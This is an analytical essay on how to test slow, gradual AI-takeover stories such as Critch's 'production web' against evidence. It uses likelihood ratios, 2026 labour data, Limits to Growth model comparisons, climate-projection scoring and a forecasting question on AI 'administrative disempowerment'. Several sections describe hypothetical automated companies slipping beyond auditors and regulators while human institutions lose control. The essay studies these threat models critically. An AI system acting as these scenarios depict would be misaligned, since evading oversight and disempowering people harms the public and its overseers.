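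The story first departs from ordinary automation at the fourth step, when regulators try to find out what the companies are doing and can't. Computerised accounting has, if anything, given auditors more records to check. A large sector that pays its bills and sells its goods but that no outside auditor can follow would be new.

Critch then varies the story, which makes it harder to grade, though every version ends the same way. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on spending and its purpose. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and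 everyone who depends on them.

The variants illustrate what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray walker catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition rewards faster production whichever jobs are automated first, so the process keeps heading towards the same result.

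The order of events is therefore not a prediction, because one of the variants fits even if engineers lose their jobs before managers do or banks keep excellent records. In all of the variants, human institutions fall behind "eventually", the same word that left Christiano's post without a deadline. Critch is more definite about how people will see the outcome. Christiano thought they might never agree that the world had gone wrong, but in the production web they come to know it "with collective certainty". A grader could check that with an opinion poll, but only once it was too late to act.

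A much faster variant does give a timeline. A company releases software for automated trading organisations on Day 1, five of them exist by Day 30, and by Day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Early in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories. These events would be easy to distinguish from ordinary competition, and a grader who knew when Day 1 was could score the story within months. But Critch takes no position on how fast events would actually unfold.

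### What a match is worth

The likelihood ratio shows how little it may be worth when an early step of the story comes true. Suppose that employment falls in some office occupation, and that this had a probability of 0.9 under the production web and 0.8 under ordinary automation. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are invented. The ratio is

0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

A reader who starts by giving the production web a 20% chance and ordinary automation 80% should raise the production web to about 22%. Four independent matches of this kind multiply the odds by 1.125⁴, or about 1.6, which raises it to 29%.

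Now suppose the reader sees something that had a probability of 0.5 under the production web and only 0.05 under ordinary automation. The ratio is 10, which moves the reader from 20% to 71%. It would take about twenty shrinking occupations to have the same effect. A shrinking occupation was more likely to appear if the story was true, at 0.9 instead of 0.5, but the new evidence is stronger because it was much less likely under ordinary automation.

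If an occupation doesn't shrink, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, which cancels nearly six matches. Someone who counts shrinking occupations and ignores the stable ones will end up far too confident in the story.

Even the figure of 1.6 is usually too high, because it assumes the four matches are independent. Within each account, learning that one occupation had shrunk would have to leave the chances for the next one unchanged. In practice a recession, a rise in interest rates or a single good AI model can shrink several occupations at once. For two observations A and B, the correct calculation is

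ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × ratio(B, given A)

If each decline after the first is almost certain on both accounts, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.01. All four declines together then give a ratio of about 1.16.

A pattern across occupations can be evidence even when the individual declines are not, but only if someone has worked out beforehand that the production web and ordinary automation imply different patterns. If the production web made the four occupations decline together or not at all, while ordinary automation made each decline independently, then seeing all four decline would give a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8⁴, or about 2.2, in favor of the production web.

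### The labour data of 2026

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The Goldman count could easily be too low as a measure of jobs lost to AI, because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink when people leave and aren't replaced. It could also be too high, because it relies on the companies' own explanations.

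A similar count from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas suggests that those explanations are unreliable. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives the November figure as 20,992. AI's abilities didn't fall and then recover over those months, so most of the movement probably comes from the timing of a few large announcements or from what companies find it convenient to say.

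The two counts are also correlated evidence. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) warns against adding them because nobody has published how much they overlap. A reader who cites both is probably counting many of the same layoffs twice.

A survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is more informative because it has a comparison group. Infobae reports that 11% of the companies using AI had cut staff in the past year, against 12% of those not using it, and that 39% of the AI users had grown. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, so this doesn't prove that AI is harmless to employment. But it suggests that the announcements are a poor guide to what is happening across the economy.

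The layoff count can't help us choose between the two accounts, because companies replace staff with software in both, and neither specifies how many should have done so by October 2026. Even the story's early steps are far from complete, since only about a quarter of US workplaces use AI. In the production web, machines end up building what machines need, but for now the AI industry still needs many human workers, such as electricians. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022.

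Call centres offer better evidence that AI is replacing an occupation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The last eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009 are the only ones that show a fall from the year before. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew about as fast as other office work until the release of ChatGPT. It has since stalled or shrunk, while other office jobs have kept growing.

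Some of the decline in rich countries may come from jobs moving abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that employers can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. But relocation alone can't explain a worldwide fall, so AI is a plausible cause of at least part of it.

This is evidence against the view that AI has no effect on employment. It does much less to distinguish the production web from ordinary automation, which typically takes over one kind of work while others continue. Half of the call-centre workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. That is bad for them, but it also happened in earlier waves of automation. If anything, growth in the neighbouring occupations puts the ratio slightly below 1, because in Critch's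 story the software spreads through nearly all of them. A defender of the story can answer that the software hasn't had time to spread that far.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). This is not clear evidence against the production web, because the workers in Critch's story leave with generous retirement packages, and statisticians don't count retired people as unemployed. The unemployment rate could therefore stay low through the third step.

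About 178,000 people dropped out of the US workforce in November. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) gives two ordinary reasons why fewer people are competing for work: the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and the retirement of the baby boomers. AI may have some effect that mostly doesn't show in the unemployment rate, and Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that it could be appearing as slower hiring. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that over a year AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, but adds that the true effect was probably smaller. An effect of that size fits either account, so the unemployment figure also has a ratio close to 1.

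Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027, and think a recession could bring much of the loss at once. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't climb back. If the next recession permanently removes a large number of office jobs, many people will presumably say that the slow-failure stories have started to come true. But ordinary automation has produced the same pattern four times, so the job losses would be weak evidence for those stories. A fall in workers' share of national income would be similarly weak evidence.

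### Stories without opponents

Employment data can't show whether a process is robust in Critch's sense, because testing robustness requires an intervention. To find out whether the walkers would still reach the restaurant if one of them were distracted, someone has to distract one and see what happens. The equivalent test for the production web is a serious attempt to correct it. If the story is right, such attempts fail, whereas under ordinary economic change they often work.

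Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks writers of gradual scenarios have neglected opposing feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two such scenarios: the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of smaller AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. Both explain the growing danger using only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. He finds no opposing feedback in either and very little conflict, with people mostly looking on.

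Jedlička thinks this is implausible because new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters fought for protective rules on AI in 2023. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop differently because their institutions are very different. A global loss of human influence would require much the same result in all of them.

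He adds that predictions of AI catastrophe can be self-defeating if enough people act on them. He calls the extreme case a social singularity, the point at which people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect AI development.

Jedlička doesn't discuss Critch, and the charge that gradual scenarios omit opposition would be unfair to the production web, in which regulators impose reporting rules, some countries hold out for a while, and citizens demand a shutdown. A weaker version of the charge does apply. All this resistance fails within a paragraph, mainly because lenient countries outcompete strict ones, and Critch doesn't explain why the large economies couldn't agree on common rules and exclude companies that break them. He still calls the problems tractable and recommends reducing competitive pressure, but he claims that aligning or shutting down one AI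 system or company won't be enough. The post doesn't specify how broad a successful correction would have to be to count against the story.

Defenders of gradual scenarios can reply that past opposition worked because people had leverage. Employers gave way to strikers because they needed workers, and governments listened to citizens because they needed their taxes and military service. If AI removes those needs, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, past successful resistance is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. Resistance may also never form. In the fast version of the production web, the automated organisations give people free houses, cars and yachts, and nearly everyone is delighted.

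Jedlička concedes much of this. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected course before, but that does not guarantee they could do so against systems smarter than they are. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

The reply is a good reason not to dismiss the stories, but it also gives their defenders a new way to avoid a bad score. If a correction succeeds, they can say that people still had leverage and the test came too early. To prevent this, they would have to state in advance how much automation it takes before corrections stop working.

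### Making failed correction a fair test

Regulation often fails, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. Lobbyists weaken rules, governments lose interest, and courts overturn laws. If a grader asks only whether an AI regulation failed, the probability of a yes might be 0.7 under the production web and 0.5 under ordinary politics, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The 2026 ballot measures against data centres don't help distinguish the two either.

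The observation has to be a failure that ordinary politics would rarely produce. For example, a government might require the automated companies in one industry to let outside auditors trace any large transaction to its purpose. The grader would count a failure only if the government kept the rule in force and paid for its enforcement, and the auditors still couldn't trace most of a random sample of those transactions three years later. If the government repealed the rule after six months, the test would be void. Once automation was well advanced, such a failure might reasonably have a probability of 0.5 under the production web and 0.05 under ordinary automation, a likelihood ratio of 10.

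If the auditors could trace the transactions, that would also be evidence, with a ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. Five independent successes would divide the odds on the story by about 25. Results from five countries that copied the same law and hired the same auditing firms would not be independent, so the institutional differences that Jedlička describes would help a grader. Similar results in China, the United States and the European Union would be much more convincing than repeated results in one of them.

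A grader doesn't have to wait for a correction to fail, because the accounts already differ on what will happen to checking. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose bun grows as the meat shrinks: AI does more of the core task, and people spend more time on supervision and verification. In the production web, checking shrinks because it slows companies down. If heavily automated companies keep adding people who check the machines and find and fix errors, that favours Narayanan's account. If companies drop the checks and gain market share from rivals that keep them, that favours Critch's.

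Critch's mechanism also requires fierce competition. The political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why managers might keep employees whose work AI could do, including having someone to share the blame and having people to boss around. In the production web, companies that keep such employees should lose out to automated rivals. If they were still doing well after many years alongside those rivals, competitive pressure would be weaker than the story requires.

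The objection that a test came too early is harder to answer, but a grader could look for a trend instead of a single result. The grader would fix the criteria beforehand, record attempts at correction across many industries, and compare each industry's success rate with its level of automation. If people lose leverage as automation advances, corrections should fail more often in the most automated industries, even if most still succeed overall. Ordinary automation doesn't imply that the success rate would fall. The comparison could still mislead, since the most automated industries may also be the richest and have the best lobbyists. Following the same industries for years as they automate would reduce that problem, although their lobbying budgets might well grow at the same time.

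## The Limits to Growth (1972): a slow-collapse story that has been graded for decades

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, put numbers on its story of slow collapse, which Christiano and Critch did not do for their stories about AI. It described how the world economy could outgrow its resources and then decline during the twenty-first century, with no single event to mark the turn. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. Researchers have repeatedly compared the book's curves with data, and they ran into a problem that anyone grading a slow decline before it starts will probably face.

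### A model with curves

The team built a computer model, World3, with five linked parts: population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. It treats the world as a single unit and runs from 1900 to 2100. The team adjusted it to reproduce history roughly up to 1970, then varied the assumptions to produce twelve scenarios, each a set of curves.

The best-known scenario is the standard run, or business as usual, which keeps the relationships of 1900 to 1970. Industry grows by investing part of its output in more machinery, and uses up resources as it does. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains what happens next. At first, extracting resources takes only 5% of industrial capital. Once about half the resources have gone, the share climbs steeply, and it reaches 60% when a quarter remain. Too little capital is then left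 to replace worn-out factories or to supply farms and hospitals. In the standard run's curves, industrial output per person falls from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030 by roughly half a billion a decade, according to Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*

Three other scenarios matter for the grading. In BAU2, as later researchers call it, the world starts with twice the resources, and pollution causes the collapse instead. "Comprehensive technology" adds recycling, cleaner industry and higher crop yields, which in the 1972 version delay the collapse until late in the century. "Stabilized world" adds smaller families and deliberate limits on industrial growth, and avoids collapse.

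The Limits to Growth says its graphs are predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word" and show tendencies, not values for particular years. In every scenario the world economy is still growing in 2000, so, as Turner points out, critics were wrong to claim for decades that the book had forecast collapse by then.

### Turner's comparisons

Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 on eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, services and industrial output per person, remaining resources, and pollution. He measured the gap between curve and data in 2000, both in value and in rate of change. He also calculated a normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD) for the whole period:

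NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

A result of 0.2 means the typical gap is a fifth of the average observed value. The standard run scored below 0.2 on everything except the death rate. The other two scenarios did worse. In the comprehensive technology scenario, for example, food per person in 2000 was twice the observed level. Turner called the result "considerable but not complete confirmation" of the dynamics of overshoot and collapse.

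His own figures are a reason for more caution. The standard run's population in 2000 matched the data almost exactly, but only because its birth rate was 15% too high and its death rate 40% too high, and the two errors cancelled. The run also used up resources about 1.8 to 5 times as fast as the data indicated, depending on how much fuel was originally in the ground. Resource depletion triggers the collapse in the standard run, so this mismatch matters more than the match on population.

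In 2014 Turner extended most of the data to 2010 and compared the curves by eye, without recalculating the statistics. The standard run still fitted best. He also tried to check the model's mechanism directly. Oil producers were using roughly 5% to 10% of the energy they produced to get more, which is close to the share of capital that World3 assigns to extracting a resource when half of it is gone. This is a better test than matching population curves, but it covers only oil, and it checks the model just before that share starts to rise steeply.

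### Curves that separate late

The next comparison, Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), found that a different scenario fitted the data best. It used a 2004 version of World3 and added two variables, human welfare and ecological footprint, for a total of ten. Most of the data series started in 1990 and ended between 2015 and 2020. Herrington used Turner's measures and counted the variables for which each of four scenarios was the closest fit, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology was closest for seven variables, BAU2 for six, business as usual for four and stabilized world for three. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count.

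One of the two leading scenarios, BAU2, ends in collapse. The other, comprehensive technology, has only a moderate decline in its 2004 version. The table gives Herrington's percentage gaps between model and data in the latest year for the six variables she measured with a single data series each.

| Variable | Business as usual | BAU2 | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
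| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Birth rate | −17 | −10 | −10 | −22 |
| Death rate | 15 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 | 19 | 18 | 13 |

Herrington treated a gap of up to 20% as acceptable, and 23 of the 24 entries pass. Stabilized world passes on five of the six variables, although it assumes that from 2002 humanity chose smaller families and limited its industrial output, which didn't happen. Comprehensive technology has pollution emissions falling 10% between 2000 and 2020, while actual carbon dioxide emissions rose. A scenario can therefore fit the data well even when its assumptions are false.

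Herrington gives the reason: in several cases the scenarios don't separate much until 2020. The likelihood ratio shows how little a good fit is worth before then. Suppose that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, that one scenario matches the measured value exactly, and that a rival misses it by d%. The ratio in favour of the first scenario is

exp(d² / (2 × 10²))

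The scenarios in the table differ by at most 5 points on food per person. With d = 5, the ratio is 1.13, which is almost no evidence. If the scenarios later move 30 points apart, the ratio is about 90. More years of data from the early period don't help much, because errors in global statistics tend to persist from year to year.

This late divergence is the main difficulty in grading the book. All the scenarios must share the same past and present, and they differ mostly in what stops the growth. A good fit during the growth phase shows that the modellers described growth well, but it is little help in judging whether a decline will follow. By the time there is enough data to tell, the warning is no longer much use.

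Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tried to improve the model's fit. They used a computer search to vary 35 of its parameters and bring eight variables closer to data from the last 50 years (30 for services). They measured error with a weighted NRMSD, calculated on yearly growth rates for five of the variables, so their scores can't be compared directly with Turner's. The total error fell from 0.332 for business as usual to 0.272, although the fit for food, resources and welfare got worse. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion still causes a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, and pollution peaks about 50 years later than in business as usual.

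Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110, and labour force participation rises from 75% to 102%. A search with 35 adjustable parameters can reduce the error in ways that have nothing to do with how the world works. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, and they advise against relying on the timing of the peaks. This is sensible, but it means an uneventful 2030 would barely count against the model.

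They also found that business as usual fitted slightly better than BAU2, with a total error of 0.332 against 0.347, whereas Herrington had found the reverse. When scenarios are this close, the choice of data series and weights can determine which one fits best.

### Whether the comparisons vindicate the book

Turner's work persuaded many people that the book had been right. In a CSIRO press release, *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future* (2008), he said the main claims against the modelling were false. Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* summed up his conclusion as the world being "on track for disaster". In her submitted manuscript, Herrington called the close fit a testament to the original team's work, but the published version omits this.

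Turner argues mainly that the parts of World3 affect one another, so a serious flaw in one part would spread and produce several visible errors. The good fit is therefore some evidence that the model is sound. This is reasonable, but his own result for births and deaths shows that two errors can also hide each other.

The economists who attacked the book were mostly disputing a part of the curves that the data hadn't reached. Robert Solow objected in 1973 that World3 has no prices. As a resource becomes scarce, its price should rise, giving people a reason to use less of it or find a substitute. Herrington replies that prices still don't reflect the full cost of pollution and depletion, and that even the scenarios with very fast technical progress end in decline. Either side could be right. Turner estimates that between 76% and 91% of the world's original energy resources remained in 2000,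 far above the 50% at which extraction costs start to rise steeply in the model, so Solow and the modellers could both have expected growth up to then.

The standard run contained one early, dated test. *On the cusp of global collapse*, a 2012 paper by Turner, dated that scenario's collapse to about 2015. Read strictly, this was a miss, because in 2023 Nebel and colleagues found slower growth in industrial production but no turning point. A charitable grader can answer that the 1972 team told readers not to take the dates literally. Turner had also found that cheaper extraction of shale oil and similar fuels would delay the model's collapse by up to two decades and make it steeper. This was an honest revision, because he published it before 2015, but it moved the test to the 2030s.

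The standard run also appears to get a second date right, but this probably shouldn't count as a hit. Its death rate starts rising in about 2020, and the world's death rate did rise that year, for the first time since 1964. But the actual rise came from a pandemic, which World3 doesn't include, rather than from the shortages of food and health services that raise the death rate in the model.

The comparisons therefore show that the book didn't predict collapse by 2000 and that its growth curves were roughly right. They don't show that World3 beats a simpler method, because Turner and Herrington didn't compare its scenarios with forecasts from any other method. Extending the trends of 1970 in a straight line might have worked about as well.

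### Grading climate models on the emissions that occurred

Climate researchers have graded their old projections in a way that deals with some of these problems. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Each projection combines a claim about physics, how much the Earth warms in response to a given push (called a forcing), with a guess about how large the forcing will be. The forcing comes mostly from greenhouse gases and is measured in watts per square metre. Its size depends on economic growth, technology and policy, which physicists aren't expected to predict.

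Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected and observed warming directly. They called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, and 10 of the 17 passed. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so the result is the implied warming from a doubling. Fourteen of the 17 passed this test.

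Scenario B in the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 paper is the best-known forecast that looks more accurate after correcting for its assumed forcings. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcings also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real ones. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is small enough, given the uncertainties, to count as consistent with observations.

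The adjustment can also turn a hit into a miss. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell got the warming about right but failed the second test. Like several models of its time, it left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, so it projected too much warming for a given forcing. It also included no greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too small. The two errors cancelled, much as World3's errors in births and deaths did. In all, the adjustment turned five misses into hits and one hit into a miss. The average skill score, which compares each projection with a forecast of no change, was 0.69 on both tests, so the adjustment mostly changed which projections scored well.

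A projection may pass both tests partly by luck. In an account of the study on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, a co-author called the most accurate early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) objects that the estimates of warming per unit of forcing are unreliable because the data series are too short and the regression is wrongly specified.

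The second test uses conditional scoring, which means grading a causal claim given the inputs that actually occurred, instead of grading the author's guess about those inputs. Unlike recalibration, this adjustment could make a projection's score worse, because Hausfather and colleagues took the forcings from independent estimates. Nebel and colleagues chose parameter values to make World3's output fit the data, so their total error could only go down.

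### The equivalent question for AI

For a slow-failure story about AI, the conditional question is whether human influence fall as much as the story predicted for the level of AI adoption reached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story predicts AI systems will approve 60% of corporate spending by 2032 and that some index of human influence will fall by 30 points as a result. If the share reaches only 30% and the index falls by 15 points, the story fails a direct test, but it was right that each extra percentage point of adoption lowers the index by half a point. If the share reaches 60% and the index barely moves, the story fails both tests. If the index falls by 30 points while AI approves only 5% of spending, the forecast looks like a success, but something else probably caused most of the fall.

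Conditional scoring would help with the missing dates. An author who can't say when AI will take over purchasing might still be able to say what will happen afterward.

But the analogy with climate fails in several ways. The simplest is that slow-failure stories about AI have no model, units or curves. Turner could report that World3's death rate was 40% too high, and his critics could check his calculation. Nobody can make a similar comparison between human influence in 2026 and Christiano's story, because the story contains no figure and influence has no agreed unit, although researchers have recently proposed some measures. Adoption is easier to measure, but the share of firms that use AI is very different from the share of decisions they leave to it.

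Another difference is that the standard run's response isn't proportional, since little goes wrong until half the resources have gone. Hausfather and colleagues could use a simple ratio because warming is roughly proportional to forcing when the forcing changes slowly, and they warn that the method breaks down for a scenario whose forcings are very different from the real ones. Slow-failure stories about AI resemble the standard run, because people keep correcting the systems successfully until, at some point, they can't. A small loss of influence at low adoption would then be weak evidence of what happens at high adoption, so the problem of late divergence returns. A grader can at least read from World3's curves roughly when the scenarios should separate, but has to infer this from the order of events in Critch's story.

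Conditioning on adoption also leaves part of the story ungraded. Graders of climate models could fairly replace the modellers' guesses about emissions with the real figures, because emissions were an input to the models. But in the production web story, competitive pressure to adopt AI is half of the mechanism. If adoption stalls, a grader who looks only at influence per unit of adoption will miss that this half failed, so the claim about competition needs its own score.

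An author could still supply rough versions of the missing curves. For the audit test of the production web, for example, they could write down the success rates they expect when AI approves a quarter, half and three-quarters of an industry's spending, and then the rates they would expect under ordinary automation. If the two sets of rates matched at a quarter and at half, graders would know in advance that success at those levels would not favor either account.

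## The "administrative disempowerment" question (2024): turning slow failure into a yes-or-no event

A forecaster who can't draw curves for a slow-failure story can look for an event that would be much more likely if the story were coming true, and ask whether it happens. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events for AI risk in general. One of their questions, about what they called "administrative disempowerment", is whether AI systems will have shut large numbers of people out of their savings, elections, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs by 2030. The question overlaps with the slow-failure stories, and it has the date and thresholds that Christiano and Critch left out.

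### How the team found its questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-term forecasts. Interviewees first estimated the chance of the study's "ultimate question", AI-caused human extinction by 2100. The team counted this as happening if the world's population fell below 5,000 and AI was a proximate cause. Interviewees then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate a lot.

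The team turned these ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, then about 20 minutes on each question in a much shorter list. Eleven experts also rated some of the questions on that list. At the start, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, while the experts put it at 16.8%.

### Value of information

The team ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about the ultimate question. This value depends on how likely the event is and how much the forecaster would learn from it.

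The calculation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. When a forecaster's probability of extinction moves from p to q, the divergence is

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For an event c and the ultimate question U, the value of information averages this over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

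Learning whether U will happen has the highest possible value, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p = P(U). Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives a percentage. An irrelevant question scores 0%, and a question whose answer would reveal whether U will happen scores 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 30%. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster has to lower the estimate to 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Using natural logarithms, the two divergences are 0.154 and 0.017, so

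VOI = 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044

The maximum is 0.325, so the question scores about 14%.

By this measure, the interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites (p = .025). The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that result was not statistically significant.

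As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the sites, because their users mostly choose questions that are interesting in themselves. One popular question was whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, which has little bearing on extinction. Most of the interview questions, but none of the popular ones, had also passed a filter that relied partly on quick ratings by the same eight superforecasters.

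Administrative disempowerment scored 3.55% of the maximum, second in the published table. A question about AI systems causing more than a million unintended deaths, followed by an ineffective response, came first with 6.34%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Even 3.55% is modest compared with the figures in a related study by the institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which at least half of the participants in each group had a question worth 5% to 10% of what an oracle could tell them.

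One superforecaster, for whom the question scored 25%, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the 3.55% average. The other seven scores average about 0.5%. The superforecaster with the high score gave administrative disempowerment only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their estimated extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which it happens (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, out of 0.001). Without that one answer, the average for all the interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by about a third.

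McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an unusual opinion in a small sample may represent a real faction. That is reasonable, but this person's opinion was unstable. In the quick round two months earlier, the same person's answers had given the question a score of 1.8%, and the group's average was 0.26%. The experts provide some independent support, since they also ranked administrative disempowerment first among the questions resolving by 2030. But only five of them rated it, and an outlier raised their average of 1.26% too. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, so a larger study could easily produce a different order.

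The forecasters also found the task hard. Some at first gave answers implying that extinction together with the event was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately several decades ahead, let alone say how a forecast for 2100 should depend on events in 2030.

### Five ways to get a yes

The question resolves yes if AI systems do any one of the following in any one country by 2030.

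| What AI systems do | Threshold | Duration | Comparison offered by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic entities' assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | At least a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Keep citizens from voting, or throw out their votes, in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of citizens of voting age | One national election | Felons who can't vote are about 2.5% of the US voting-age population |
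| Restrict movement, through travel bans or by revoking documents | More than 3% of residents | At least 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restrict access to the internet, or to parts or functions of it that aren't illegal at the time | More than 10% of the population | At least 3 months | None |
| Legally restrict access to some type or area of housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens | At least a year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

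The expert who suggested the idea had a narrower version in mind, in which AI locks many people "out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative domain. This causes significant harm, and the response is insufficient, perhaps a clumsy workaround or security theatre. The question's final wording requires neither the harm nor the poor response.

The question writers simplified the question to make it easier to resolve while trying to keep the expert's meaning, and they removed conditions that made a yes or a no too close to certain. They also considered false positives, in which the question resolves yes although what it stands for hasn't happened, and false negatives, in which it resolves no although what it stands for has happened. Removing the two conditions makes the question easier to resolve but allows more false positives.

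People disagree widely about the chance of a yes. The superforecasters gave it 16% on average and the experts 37%. The play-money prediction market *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* on Manifold stood at 34% in December 2025. It had only five traders and had shown the same figure in March, so the price is very weak evidence. In January 2025, 16 forecasters on a Metaculus question with the same title put the chance at 7.9%.

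The only comment under the Manifold market objected that the criteria are far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment". To the commenter, the phrase sounded more like AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail or force. The commenter wanted a more dramatic event, whereas someone worried about slow failure might want a less dramatic one. Either could fairly complain that the five triggers measure how many people AI keeps out of something, not who controls the institutions.

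### When a yes would mislead

Ordinary fraud control already comes fairly close to the first trigger. The 800,000 accounts that UK banks froze equal about 1.2% of the country's population, above the 1% threshold. One person can hold several accounts, and many of the freezes presumably ended within a year, so probably far fewer people lost access for a full year. But if banks had AI systems run the same checks and took longer to review the freezes, the question could resolve yes even though managers and regulators were still firmly in charge.

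Australia's social media law is a real-world test of the fourth trigger. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Some of the age checks use face scans, which users could repeat without limit, according to SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists "proactive AI enforcement" among its methods. It has removed 1,536,000 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. The restrictions have lasted well over three months, and social media is part of the internet, so the trigger now depends on whether AI systems have restricted access for more than 10% of Australians, or about 2.8 million people.

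Based on the largest figures, the answer seems to be yes. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Five million is about 18% of the population. But eSafety warns that the figures count accounts, not people, and that many users have several accounts and some accounts were inactive.

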